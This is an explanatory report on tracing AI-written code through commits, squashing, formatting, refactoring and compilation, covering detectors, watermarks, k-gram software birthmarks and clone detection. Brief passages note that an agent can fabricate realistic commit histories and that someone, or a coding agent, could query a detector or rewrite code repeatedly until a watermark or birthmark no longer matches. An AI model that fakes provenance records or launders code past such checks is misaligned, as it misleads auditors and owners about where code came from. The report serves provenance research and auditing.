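# Tracing AI-generated code through software supply chains after reformatting and refactoring

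## What tracing code means and how code changes on its way

A software supply chain includes everything that goes into a finished program and everyone who handles it: the programmers, the libraries they use, the services that store and build the code, and the registries that distribute it. Large language models, which generate text and code on request, now write some of the code in that chain. Many work inside coding agents, programs that let a model read a project, edit its files, run its tests and propose the result to the maintainers. Tracing such code means establishing its provenance, which is its origin and modification history, including who or what wrote it. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) compares provenance to a chain of custody, in which every piece of software in use can be traced to particular commits (saved changes) and to whoever built it.

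After a security failure, a company may need to know which model release produced the faulty code so that it can warn the provider and look for the same fault elsewhere. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) notes that in a licensing dispute, someone has to show whose model reproduced the protected code. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) adds that a team reviewing a change it knows a machine wrote can run the checks that machine-written code most often fails. The same paper assumes that the analyst has only the code, with no metadata, editor logs or account information. An auditor inside the company usually has more, such as the repository's history and perhaps signed build records.

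### Four questions

"Tracing" runs together four questions that call for different evidence.

Models and people often both contribute to the same piece of code, but AI-code detection, which tries to determine whether a model wrote the code, assumes that only one of them did. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) audited 325 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers accepted) from a dataset that credits them to coding agents. The agent had made every substantive change in 67.1% of them. In 21.8% an agent and a human had both made substantive changes, in 6.2% a human had made them all, and the rest were unclear. The dataset also has errors among the pull requests it lists as human. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), estimates that 5.5% of these show visible signs that an AI tool wrote the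 code or its description, a figure that excludes AI help that left no trace.

Some files also mix human-written and AI-written lines. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (2026) tests detectors on such files. On the benchmark's "nontrivial" files from the model GPT-OSS-120b, the detector DroidDetect flagged 99.4% of the AI-written lines, but nearly three-quarters of all the lines it flagged were human-written.

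Model attribution means identifying which model wrote a piece of code. A company that has to notify a model's provider gains little from knowing only that the code is machine-written. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) calls attribution significantly harder than telling machine-written code from human-written code. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) treat the two as separate tasks and ask only for the model's family, not the exact release. Even so, they judge current detectors far from practical use.

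Tracing code can mean finding the earlier code it derives from, regardless of who wrote either piece. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) search a model's training data for the likely sources of a generated fragment. They note that a match does not prove that the model memorised the source or settle whether the reuse is plagiarism. They also restrict the search to exact and renamed copies, the first two of the four standard types of code clone. A fragment outside those two types may be a transformed version of one source or a generalisation over many, in which case it has no single true source. Two programs can also be similar without either deriving from the other, because both solve the same simple problem in the obvious way.

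Tracing code also means finding out how it has changed since it was written. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a tool that splits each function into basic blocks, which are runs of statements without a branch, and recovers the commit in which each block first appeared and every commit that later changed it. Such histories are easy to get wrong. In their follow-up, Rahman and colleagues compared tracking methods with about 300 lines whose histories one of them had read by hand. When a tracker that follows a line by its line number reported a modification, it was right only 35.9% of the time, largely because it counted moved lines and renamed files as changes. A tracker that follows the line itself through moves and renames was right 98.7% of the time, but it still missed about 7% of the real modifications, most often where the file contained an identical line elsewhere.

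### From an agent's session to a compiled program

Suppose a team asks a coding agent for a Python function that averages the readings of a sensor and rejects values outside the sensor's range. The agent produces the following, version V0:

```python
def average_reading(readings, low, high):
    # Skip values the sensor cannot produce
    valid = []
    for value in readings:
        if low <= value and value <= high:
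            valid.append(value)
    if len(valid) == 0:
        return None
    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

Given the readings 10, 20 and 999 and the limits 0 and 100, the function returns 15. If no reading is valid, it returns `None`.

Evidence of origin is most complete during the coding session, including the request, the model's version, each edit and each test run. Most of it isn't passed on with the code. According to *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026), the established formats for signed build records cover who performed which build or release step on which inputs, but not the intermediate states of an AI-assisted session. Machine and human work can also get mixed together before anyone saves a commit. One programmer interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) was annoyed that an assistant's output became interleaved with the programmer's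 own uncommitted work, which made the two hard to separate later.

The next step is the commit. Git, the version-control system most projects use, stores a snapshot of the files with an author, a date and a message, but its format doesn't require any mention of a model. Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026) point out in *The Ground Is Shifting* that when a developer accepts a function from GitHub Copilot and commits it, the resulting trace looks identical to that of a hand-written function. Some agents, however, add a label to the commit message.

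Maintainers then merge the work, and many squash it first, combining all the commits of a pull request into one. Bock and colleagues describe a feature that took three weeks, twenty commits and several reviewers but ended up as a single change by one author on one date. If an agent wrote the early commits and a person repaired them in later ones, the squashed commit no longer shows which changes each made. Among 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits, Bock and colleagues found at least one squash merge in 39%, up from 18% in 2016. Rebasing keeps the commits separate but replays them on a newer base, which gives them new identifiers. Of the 2,794 pull requests that Rahman and colleagues followed in their second study, 2,575 were merged by squashing or rebasing.

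When another project copies the file, its old history stays behind, and git attributes the lines to whoever pasted them. In the same study, 205,180 of the 854,139 added lines were in folders and files for third-party or tool-generated code, most of them in one bundled file. Of those 205,180 lines, 96% arrived in pull requests listed as human, though the people who submitted that code had mostly not written it.

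The new project runs an automatic formatter, which rewrites spacing and line breaks to a house style. Rahman and colleagues found that 18.8% of later edits to a line's content changed only whitespace. In one project, a commit meant to fix a style-check failure was the first to modify 128 lines written by the coding agent Devin, and 111 of those changes did not alter the code's structure. The command `git blame` shows who last changed each line, so after such a commit it shows, by default, the person who restyled the line.

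A developer then refactors the code by renaming variables, simplifying the loop or moving the range check into its own function. Merged code often changes. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues tracked every line for at least five months. Counting each pull request equally, they found that later commits had changed or deleted 24.1% of lines from supervised assistants such as Copilot, 34.5% of human lines and 38.0% of Devin's. The median time before a line changed, among those that did, was about 40 days.

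Last, a build tool packages the project and a compiler translates it. A JavaScript bundler may join hundreds of files into one and shorten the names in them. A Python package normally ships without its git history. The compiler turns the source into instructions for a processor or an interpreter, discarding comments and layout.

### Five forms of the same code

What a tracing method can still recognise after all this depends on the form in which it compares code.

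The simplest form in which to compare code is text, which keeps every character in the file, so one extra space breaks an exact match. Splitting the text into tokens, the words and symbols of the programming language such as `for`, `valid` and `<=`, drops comments and most spacing. Many tools then normalise the code, converting it to one standard form before comparison. For example, if every variable is replaced with the same placeholder, `low <= value` and `lo <= s` look the same.

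A parser arranges the tokens into an abstract syntax tree (AST). The function definition is at the top of V0's tree. Below it are an assignment, a loop containing a condition, another condition and a final return. Names and numbers are leaves of the tree, and a method can ignore them and compare only the tree's shape. Renaming then doesn't affect the comparison, but the method can also miss changes to what the code does. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a function that multiplies a price by 0.9. Renaming its variable and changing the factor to 0.8 changes what every customer pays but leaves the tree's shape the same.

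Bytecode is the instructions that Python's compiler produces for its interpreter. It omits comments and layout, but Python stores variable names alongside the instructions. Compilers that produce machine code for a processor commonly strip these names and rearrange the instructions so that the program runs faster.

Behaviour, finally, means the outputs that a program gives for chosen inputs. Comparing behaviour ignores how the code is written, so it loses every trace of the writer's habits. For example, any correct averaging function returns 15 for the readings above. The comparison also depends on which inputs are chosen. The condition `not (value < low or value > high)` agrees with V0's on every ordinary number, but it accepts NaN, the "not a number" value that software may use for a failed reading, while V0 rejects it. A test without NaN would not distinguish the two conditions.

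### Four levels of change

Choi and colleagues describe four levels of attack on a watermark, a signal deliberately put into code. The same levels apply to any change to code, whatever the motive. Each version below is made directly from V0, so if a method fails on V3, the cause is the restructuring and not an earlier rename.

Level 1 is formatting: whitespace, comments, blank lines and import order. Choi and colleagues treat all of these as invisible in the AST. For import order that is not strictly true, because imports are statements and the tree contains them in sequence, so a tool has to sort them before it compares. V1 changes the indentation and spacing and drops the comment:

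```python
def average_reading( readings, low, high ):

  valid = []

  for value in readings:
    if low <= value and value <= high:
      valid.append(value)

  if len(valid) == 0:
    return None

  return sum(valid)/len(valid)
```

Level 2 is renaming and insertion: new variable names, dead code (statements that do not affect the result) and a new order for statements that do not depend on one another. V2 has new names throughout, and a counter that never influences the result:

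```python
def mean_in_limits(samples, lo, hi):
    # Skip values the sensor cannot produce
    seen = 0
    kept = []
    for s in samples:
        seen = seen + 1
        if lo <= s and s <= hi:
            kept.append(s)
    if len(kept) == 0:
        return None
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

Level 3 is restructuring. Choi and colleagues list swaps between equivalent forms: `a < b` for `b > a`, `a + b` for `b + a`, a list comprehension (a loop in a single expression) for an ordinary loop. Extracting a piece of code into its own method, and the reverse step of inlining it, are an addition to their list; they belong here because they rearrange the tree and leave the result alone. Equivalence depends on the data, however. For numbers `a + b` equals `b + a`, but for strings of text the two differ. V3 extracts the range check, turns its comparisons round and replaces the loop:

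```python
def in_range(value, low, high):
    return value >= low and high >= value

def average_reading(readings, low, high):
    # Skip values the sensor cannot produce
    valid = [value for value in readings if in_range(value, low, high)]
    return sum(valid) / len(valid) if valid else None
```

Level 4 is model rewriting. Someone gives the whole piece to a language model and tells it to keep the behaviour, and the model chooses names, operators and structure anew. In their tests, Choi and colleagues simply asked for a refactored version with identical behaviour and no explanation. V4 illustrates what such a request might return:

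```python
def filtered_mean(samples, minimum, maximum):
    """Mean of the samples within the limits, or None."""
    accepted = tuple(filter(lambda x: minimum <= x <= maximum, samples))
    try:
        return sum(accepted) / len(accepted)
    except ZeroDivisionError:
        return None
```

All five versions return the same results for any list of numbers. Compared with V0 form by form, they look like this:

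| Form | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | differs | differs | differs | differs |
| Tokens | same | new names, added counter | differs | differs |
| AST | same | new names, added counter | differs | differs |
| Bytecode | same instructions | new names, added counter | differs | differs |
| Behaviour | same | same | same | same |

A version marked "differs" can still share features with V0. V3 keeps all of V0's variable names and its comment, which a method that scores partial similarity can use. Behaviour stays the same at every level, but an averaging function written by a programmer who had never seen V0 would also match it. The function is also short and ordinary, so even a close match in its text or tree would be weak evidence of derivation.

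### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Most of the steps V0 goes through destroy evidence, though nobody intends them to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that squashing, copying and cherry-picking (applying a single commit to another branch) can detach a label from the code it described. It recommends testing any provenance label against the team's actual workflow, including rebases, file moves, copied patches and cases where a developer adopts only part of the generated code.

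Unlike ordinary editing, deliberate removal involves choosing the change that most damages the signal. Choi and colleagues assume an adversary who knows how the watermark works but lacks the secret key. If that adversary can also query the detector, they can alter one place at a time and query again until the result changes. For a file with 10 to 30 places that can carry the signal, the number of queries needed is roughly proportional to the number of places. A watermark that survives random edits or routine maintenance may therefore not survive deliberate removal. Bock and colleagues observe that an agent can also fabricate evidence, by creating a series of commits with realistic dates, messages and changes that no human development process produced.

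It is seldom possible to tell from the finished code why it was changed. V1 would have the same text whether it came from a routine formatter or from a person hiding the code's origin. A missing label is therefore poor evidence of concealment, especially in a project that squashes its merges.

### Reading a detector's error rates

Detectors usually give each item a score and flag those that score above a threshold the user picks. Suppose four model-written functions score 90, 80, 60 and 30, and five human-written ones score 70, 40, 20, 15 and 10. With the threshold at 50, the detector flags three of the four model-written functions, a true positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five human-written ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 75 lowers the false positive rate to 0%, but it also lowers the true positive rate to 50%.

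AUROC summarizes all thresholds in one number, the chance that a random target item scores above a random other item. In the example, pairing each of the 4 model-written functions with each of the 5 human-written ones gives 20 pairs. The model-written functions that score 90 and 80 rank above all five human-written ones, the one that scores 60 ranks above four, and the one that scores 30 ranks above three. The model-written function therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5.

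A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most of its targets when false alarms must be rare. Choi and colleagues tested STONE, a method that watermarks code while the model generates it, on short programming exercises and measured an AUROC of 0.869. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 42.8% of the watermarked samples, none of which had been altered, and at 5% it detected 60.4%.

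A flag is also less likely to be correct when the target is rare. In an audit of 10,000 functions, 100 of them watermarked, a detector that performs as STONE did at the 1% setting would correctly flag about 43 functions and wrongly flag 99, so about seven in ten flags would be false.

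## Software birthmarks: recognising a program from its compiled form

Auditors often receive software only in compiled form, after a formatter, several developers and a compiler have changed it. If they suspect that it derives from a particular program, they can compare the two programs' birthmarks. A software birthmark is a set of features already present in a program, such as short runs of instructions, that an analyst can extract. Unlike a watermark, which a developer must insert before release, a birthmark needs no preparation. *Detecting Software Theft via Whole Program Path Birthmarks* (Myles and Collberg, 2004) describes how IBM used one in court, citing the order in which its code saved and restored processor registers to prove that someone had copied the built-in software of its PC-AT computer.

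### Resilience and credibility

*Design and Evaluation of Birthmarks for Detecting Theft of Java Programs* (Tamada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2004) formally defines a software birthmark. Let p and q be programs, and let f be a method that extracts a set of features from a program. Then f(p) is a birthmark of p if it is obtained from p alone and f(p) equals f(q) whenever q is a copy of p. The user chooses what counts as a copy, for example an exact duplicate or a version with every identifier renamed.

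Under the second condition, q is not a copy of p if their birthmarks differ, but q may still be independent if they are equal. Tamada, Nakamura and colleagues (2005) say in *Java Birthmarks*, a longer version of the work, that equal birthmarks do not in theory prove theft. They add that accidental matches occur mostly between very small files, so a match between two large ones is much stronger evidence.

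Myles and Collberg (2005), in *k-gram Based Software Birthmarks*, state the two properties that a good birthmark should have:

- Resilience: if p′ is the result of applying behaviour-preserving transformations T to p, then f(p) = f(p′).
- Credibility: if p and q are independent programs, even ones that do the same task, then f(p) ≠ f(q).

A birthmark can easily be resilient or credible, but not both. The presence of a loop survives almost any rewrite, but almost every other program contains a loop too. A hash of the whole file matches no other program, but changing one byte changes the hash. Practical birthmarks fall between these extremes, so analysts measure how similar two programs' birthmarks are and set a threshold for a match. Resilience then means a high true positive rate, and credibility means a low false positive rate.

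### What the compiler keeps

Most research on birthmarks uses Java, whose compiler produces class files. These contain bytecode, which the Java virtual machine runs. Each bytecode instruction has an opcode, which names the operation, and sometimes values for the operation to use.

Java bytecode omits comments and layout, as Python's does, and replaces the names of local variables with numbered slots. In an example from Oracle's specification of the virtual machine, an integer named `i` becomes local variable 1, as it would under any other name. Reformatting and renaming therefore don't change the opcodes. Some restructuring doesn't change them either. The specification shows a `for` loop and a `while` loop, both counting to 100, that compile to the same eight instructions.

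Local variable names can still survive in debugging information. IBM's *Compiling Java for optimal debugging* describes a compiler option that adds a table with the name and type of each local variable. By default, the standard compiler's debugging information includes only line numbers and the source file's name, but in 2013 a user, Kumar, reported that the build tool Gradle also kept the variable names. Class, field and method names normally stay in the compiled file unless someone runs an obfuscator, a tool that makes a program harder to read without changing what it does.

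The choice of compiler also affects the birthmark. Tamada and colleagues compiled the same 339 classes with three Java compilers and compared the resulting birthmarks in pairs. They were about 90% similar on average, but only 33% similar for some classes. An analyst who has the source code of the suspected original should therefore compile it with the same compiler as the suspect program, if known.

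### Two tests of the same birthmarks

The birthmark that Tamada and colleagues used combines four features of a class: the starting values of its fields, the sequence of its calls to well-known library methods, its chain of parent classes, and the well-known classes it uses. They reasoned that changing any of these takes effort or risks breaking the program. In their 2004 paper, they ran four obfuscators and optimisers on the build tool Apache Ant and found an average similarity of 93% between each class and its transformed version.

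When Myles and Collberg tested the same four features on another program, Conzilla, the combined similarity was 5% after one of the four obfuscators from the earlier test and 7% after another. Much of the difference comes from how the two teams made the comparison. Tamada and colleagues knew which transformed class came from which original. Myles and Collberg compared whole programs without first matching up the classes, and three of the four features depend on the order in which things appear in the files. An auditor with an unfamiliar program usually has to compare it without knowing which classes correspond.

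### Building a k-gram birthmark

Myles and Collberg proposed a birthmark made of k-grams, which are runs of k consecutive opcodes. A tool slides a window of length k along the instructions of each method, records every distinct k-gram once, and merges the sets from all methods. The resulting set does not depend on the order of classes or methods, and duplicating a block of code inside a method adds almost nothing to it.

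Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, illustrate this with four instructions: `aload_0`, `getfield`, `ifnull`, `return`. They load the current object, read one of its fields, jump elsewhere if the field is empty, and otherwise return. There are three 2-grams:

(`aload_0`, `getfield`), (`getfield`, `ifnull`), (`ifnull`, `return`)

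Now suppose that someone inverts the condition and swaps the two branches to keep the behaviour the same. The same place in the method might then read `aload_0`, `getfield`, `ifnonnull`, `return`, with these 2-grams:

(`aload_0`, `getfield`), (`getfield`, `ifnonnull`), (`ifnonnull`, `return`)

Only the first 2-gram is in both sets. The Dice index, a common measure of overlap, is twice the number of shared elements divided by the total size of the two sets, here 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33. The damage from this one edit depends on k:

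| k | k-grams in each version | Shared | Dice index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Changing one opcode can alter up to k of the k-grams, because up to k windows contain it. In a very short method, this is most of the birthmark. In a method with 100 distinct 2-grams, replacing two of them leaves a Dice index of 0.98.

Short k-grams survive editing better, but they also occur in more programs. In 222 Java programs from the internet, Myles and Collberg found only 197 different 1-grams but 634,551 different 5-grams. When they compared 111 pairs of these programs using 5-grams, 106 pairs were at most 40% similar. Of the other five pairs, one contained identical programs and four contained two versions of the same program. After one obfuscator was applied to Conzilla, the result was 93% similar to the original with 2-grams but only 62% similar with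 8-grams. Myles and Collberg recommended a k of 4 or 5.

The choice of similarity measure also affects the result. Myles and Collberg used containment, the share of the original's k-grams that also occur in the suspect program. If a thief copies a module into a program ten times its size, containment is still 100%. The Jaccard coefficient, which divides the shared k-grams by all distinct k-grams in either program, would be about 10%.

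### Birthmarks from running programs

A k-gram birthmark is static, so a tool can extract it without running the program. A dynamic birthmark comes from an execution, so it depends on the input i as well as the program p, and its definition uses f(p, i) instead of f(p). Myles and Collberg introduced one that records the path a program takes through its branches and keeps the repeated patterns in that path. They applied 34 different obfuscations to a small word-counting program, and the similarity stayed at 100% each time, even when the obfuscation had destroyed a watermark. They also knew that some changes would damage the birthmark, such as unrolling a loop or inlining a helper method called from several places.

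Schuler, Dallmeier and Lindig later tested this path-based birthmark in *A Dynamic Birthmark for Java* (2007) and found that obfuscators made it ineffective. Their alternative records short sequences of calls that a program makes to objects from Java's standard library. They tried it on six programs that read PNG images and six that parse XML, a demanding test of credibility because the programs in each group do the same job. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, no two different PNG readers scored above 0.26, while two runs of the same reader scored at least 0.99.

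The analyst has to run the program to get a dynamic birthmark, which omits any code that the chosen inputs do not reach. Recording the calls also slowed seven benchmark programs by factors of 1.17 to 14.7. Dynamic birthmarks are therefore better suited to checking a few suspect programs than to searching a large collection.

### Java files paraphrased by language models

An obfuscator applies a fixed set of transformations, while a language model can make a Level 4 change. In a July 2026 study, Fedorov and colleagues tested whether static k-gram birthmarks still work after such a change.

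The starting set was 19,277 Java source files from popular, actively maintained GitHub projects under the BSD-2-Clause licence. Of these, 1,812 compiled on their own. Removing very short and very long files left 352, each with between 31 and 1,000 lines of actual code. ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5 then each rewrote all 352 files. They were prompted to change the syntax, format and structure, preserve the functionality and avoid external libraries.

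Fedorov and colleagues dropped the rewritten files that did not compile (10 from ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, 39 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 54 from Claude-Haiku-4.5) and compared each remaining file with its original. To measure credibility, they also compared the originals with an equal number of unrelated files from other projects. They ran these comparisons for every k from 1 to 6 with six similarity functions. Three of these, Dice, Jaccard and the Simpson index, measure how much two sets overlap. The Simpson index divides the number of shared k-grams by the size of the smaller set. Two others are forms of cosine similarity, which treats each birthmark as a vector of numbers and measures the angle between the vectors. The last, edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other.

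Results are harmonic means of resilience, the share of rewritten files correctly matched to their originals, and credibility, the share of unrelated pairs correctly kept apart. For rates r and c, the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/r + 1/c). Rates of 90% and 80% give 0.85, while rates of 100% and 10% give only 0.18, so a method cannot score well by flagging every pair as a match.

| Setting | Harmonic mean | Averaged over |
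|---|---|---|
| 2-grams | 0.830 | six functions, three models |
| 3-grams | 0.822 | six functions, three models |
| Dice index | 0.946 | k from 2 to 6, three models |
| Simpson index | 0.935 | k from 2 to 6, three models |
| Edit distance | 0.276 | k from 2 to 6, three models |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.932 | k from 2 to 6, five functions |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.926 | k from 2 to 6, five functions |
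| ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 0.860 | k from 2 to 6, five functions |

Single opcodes did worst, and performance declined gradually as k rose above 2. The figures for each k are lower than those for each model because they include edit distance, which the model figures leave out. Including it lowers the average over k = 2 to 6 from about 0.91 to about 0.80.

Fedorov and colleagues suggest that edit distance failed because the models rearranged the instructions, which changes a sequence much more than a set. That is plausible, but their decision rule probably contributed. The rule counts a pair as a copy only if its similarity exceeds a threshold, which must lie between 0.5 and 1. A function that gave every copy a score of 0.4 and every unrelated pair a score of 0.1 would separate the two groups perfectly, but the rule would miss every copy. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a harmonic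 mean of about 0.5, well above the 0.276 for edit distance.

The same restriction affects the comparison between Dice and Jaccard. For any two sets, the Jaccard coefficient is J = D / (2 − D), where D is the Dice index, so both functions rank all pairs in the same order. They would perform identically if the threshold for each could be chosen freely, but Dice did better in this study. A pair with a Dice index of 0.6 has a Jaccard coefficient of 0.43, and only the Dice score is high enough for the pair to count as a copy. Dice's better result is therefore no reason for an auditor to prefer it to Jaccard.

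### How far the result carries

Even for the successful functions, the figures are upper limits. Fedorov and colleagues considered the dataset too small to split, so for each combination of settings they report the best harmonic mean they could obtain on the same files, whereas an auditor has to fix the threshold before knowing the answers.

The July study's test of credibility was also fairly easy, because the study chose its unrelated files without regard to what they do. Myles and Collberg's definition of credibility explicitly covers programs that do the same task. Two independent parsers for the same file format are likely to share more instruction sequences than a parser and an image filter.

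Rare targets are again a problem when the analyst has to search for the original. At a credibility of 94.6%, comparing one suspect file with 10,000 unrelated files would produce about 540 false matches, so a person or a second method would have to check the results.

Dropping the files that did not compile may have affected the results in either direction. A person who wanted working code would ask the model to fix the errors, and the repaired file might be closer to the original or further from it. A rewritten file that compiles may also behave differently from the original, in which case it is not a true paraphrase.

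Most importantly, nobody in the study tried repeatedly to evade detection. Each model received a general request to make the code different, with no mention of opcodes or birthmarks. Extracting a k-gram birthmark requires no secret key, so anyone with the original can compute the similarity privately and request further rewrites until it is low enough. A coding agent could run that loop automatically. The three models were also small and inexpensive. ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the one specialised for coding, was the hardest to detect and produced the fewest compilation errors, so stronger coding models may be even harder to detect.

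The study supports the narrower conclusion that a program's birthmark usually remains recognisable after a small model paraphrases the code in response to one general request, provided the analyst already has the original and the file is longer than about 30 lines.

### Comparing whole projects

A developer or an agent who reuses code usually copies part of a project, fixes it and adds features, so the result no longer does exactly what the original did. The classic definition of resilience covers only changes that preserve behaviour. *Project-wise Comparison of Software Birthmarks Using Weighted Partial Similarity* (Fedorov, Monden and colleagues, June 2026) broadens this definition by counting a program as derived from another if someone made it by reusing and modifying parts of the other, even if they also extended it.

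To test this, they collected four versions of each of 35 Java projects in ten categories, such as text editors and media players. They treated different versions of one project as examples of reuse, and different projects in the same category as independent programs. Projects in the same category are harder to tell apart than the unrelated files in the July study, because they have similar purposes.

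The basic method takes each module in one project, finds the most similar module in the other, does the same in the opposite direction and averages all the scores. This average can hide a small amount of copying. Suppose each project has 100 modules, one module is an exact copy with a score of 1, and the other 99 have best matches of 0.2. The average is about 0.21. Averaging only the top 1% of matches gives 1.

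This creates another problem, because the best matches between unrelated projects are often small, generic modules. Fedorov and colleagues therefore weight each module by the natural logarithm of its number of k-grams, divided by the largest such logarithm in either project. They multiply the similarity of two modules by the smaller of their weights. If the largest module has 2,000 k-grams, a perfect match with a module of 20 k-grams counts as only 0.39.

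With the weights and the top 1% of matches, the average harmonic mean was 0.950. The basic method scored 0.897, an older method 0.815 and random guessing 0.471. The weights were essential, because using the top 1% without them gave a median below that of random guessing.

Edit distance was the worst function in the July study but the best here, while the Simpson index fell from second best to worst. Successive versions of a project probably keep many instructions in their original order, whereas a model told to paraphrase rearranges them. The June study also allowed any threshold between 0 and 1. Which function works best therefore depends on what happened to the code, which an auditor usually does not know in advance.

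These results, too, are upper limits, because Fedorov and colleagues picked the best threshold separately for each category. They also removed third-party libraries and small modules first, which reduced the number of class files from 198,906 to 34,855. They identified the libraries from each project's build configuration, which an auditor with only the compiled product may not have. None of the test projects contained deliberately disguised code, so the study does not show how well the method would work on code that an agent had both extended and paraphrased.

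### What a match can establish

A birthmark is useful only if the analyst has a candidate original to compare with. For open-source code, the analyst can search a collection of public projects. If the original is private, or if a model produced it in a session that nobody saved, the analyst may not be able to find it.

A birthmark also cannot show that a model wrote the code. The same compiled instructions give the same birthmark whether a person or a model produced the source, and a person's careful rewrite can match the original as closely as a model's paraphrase. Myles and Collberg argue more generally that a birthmark cannot prove authorship and can only support the claim that one program is a copy of another.

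A birthmark match does not show which program was copied from the other. The Dice index is the same whichever program comes first, and the analyst must decide which program is the original before calculating containment. Two programs can also match because both contain code from a third. The analyst needs dates, repository histories or other records to settle these questions.

An auditor is in a stronger position if the company saved the agent's original output. A close birthmark match between that output and part of the shipped program would be evidence that the part derives from the agent's session. The auditor would still need the saved record to show that a model wrote the original.

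## Clone detection and what its benchmarks measure

A birthmark comparison needs a candidate original. An auditor who has source code can look for one with a clone detector, a tool that compares many pieces of code and reports similar pairs. Developers mostly use clone detectors for maintenance, since a fault in one copy of a function probably needs fixing in the others. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Microsoft where developers found a snippet that could corrupt memory, searched for clones of it and found three more snippets with similar faults.

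### Four types of clone

Researchers have no generally accepted definition of a clone, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, point out. The usual classification has four types:

- Type 1: the two pieces are identical except for whitespace, layout and comments.
- Type 2: names and literal values, such as numbers, may differ too.
- Type 3: the pieces are similar, but one has statements that the other lacks or that someone has modified.
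- Type 4: the pieces do the same thing but have dissimilar syntax.

Types 1 to 3 are syntactic clones, and Type 4 clones are semantic clones. The types describe how two pieces of code differ, while the four levels of change describe what someone did to one of them, so the two scales line up only roughly:

| Version | Change to V0 | Type of clone |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Level 1: new formatting | Type 1 |
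| V2 | Level 2: new names, added counter | Type 3 (Type 2 without the counter) |
| V3 | Level 3: extracted range check, new loop form | Type 3 or 4, depending on the measure |
| V4 | Level 4: model rewriting | Type 4 |

A Level 1 change can also produce a Type 3 clone, because reordering imports moves statements. A model asked for a Level 4 rewrite may return any type of clone from Type 1 to Type 4, depending on how much it changes the code.

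V3 is hard to classify because the usual definition sets no limit on how many statements can change before a Type 3 clone becomes a Type 4 clone. V0 has eight lines without its comment, and V3 shares only the function header, so V3 is a Type 4 clone when compared by line. It looks more like Type 3 when every name is replaced with the same placeholder and tokens are matched in any order, because 47 of V3's 60 tokens (78%) then have a counterpart in V0. But the same count also gives a high figure for V4, which matches 41 of V0's 54 tokens (76%). Short Python functions consist mostly of names, brackets and punctuation, so almost any two of them overlap heavily.

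Only Type 4 requires both pieces of code to do the same thing. The two pricing functions mentioned earlier, with factors of 0.9 and 0.8, are Type 2 clones.

### How detectors compare code

Text-based detectors look for matching lines or characters. They find Type 1 clones after removing comments and layout, but renaming a variable changes every line that contains it, so those lines no longer match. Token-based detectors normalise names and often literal values, so they also find Type 2 clones and the more lightly edited Type 3 clones.

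Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, measure token similarity with the Levenshtein ratio. The Levenshtein distance d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. For sequences of m and n tokens,

ratio = (max(m, n) − d) / max(m, n)

V0 has 54 tokens. Once the names are normalised, V2 has the same 54 plus 8 for its counter, so the distance is 8 and the ratio is (62 − 8) / 62 = 0.87.

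Tree-based detectors look for matching subtrees of the AST. An added statement leaves the subtrees around it intact, so these detectors detect the same three types. V3 is difficult for them because a list comprehension and an ordinary loop have different subtrees.

Other detectors build a program dependence graph, which shows where one statement supplies data to another or controls whether it runs. The graph ignores the order of independent statements. V2's graph still contains all of V0's, and no path leads from the counter to the returned value. Such detectors can therefore match code with reordered or interleaved statements, including some Type 4 clones. V3 is harder to match because its range check has moved to a separate function. Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues (2026) write in *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* that building and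 analysing detailed graphs often takes too much computation for large codebases.

Neural detectors learn from labelled examples. Many convert each piece of code into an embedding, a list of numbers, and adjust the network until clones have similar embeddings. They then calculate the cosine similarity of two embeddings z₁ and z₂, (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖), and report a clone if it reaches a chosen threshold. The three neural detectors that Kitsios and colleagues tested take different inputs. CodeBERT takes the code as text, and ASTNN takes pieces of its AST. CodeGrid places the tokens in a grid that preserves the file's layout and processes the grid like an image, so a formatter changes its input. General-purpose language models need no special training, because the user can give them both pieces and ask whether they do the same thing.

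Neural detectors and language models can in principle detect all four types of clone. However, Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide in every case whether two others behave identically, so Type 4 detection is always an approximation.

Running the code is another way to approximate it. In *HyClone*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) first ask a language model whether two Python functions are clones. If it answers no, the model writes test inputs for each function, and the system runs both functions on all of them. The pair counts as a clone if at least 80% of the outputs agree on each set of inputs. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a different output is a concrete counterexample, but agreement on some inputs leaves the others unresolved. In a test on 751 pairs, HyClone found 81% to 85% of the clones, depending on the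 model, while GPT-4o-mini alone found only 6%. But about half of the pairs HyClone flagged were not clones, and it flagged 17% to 20% of all the non-clones.

### Similarity without derivation

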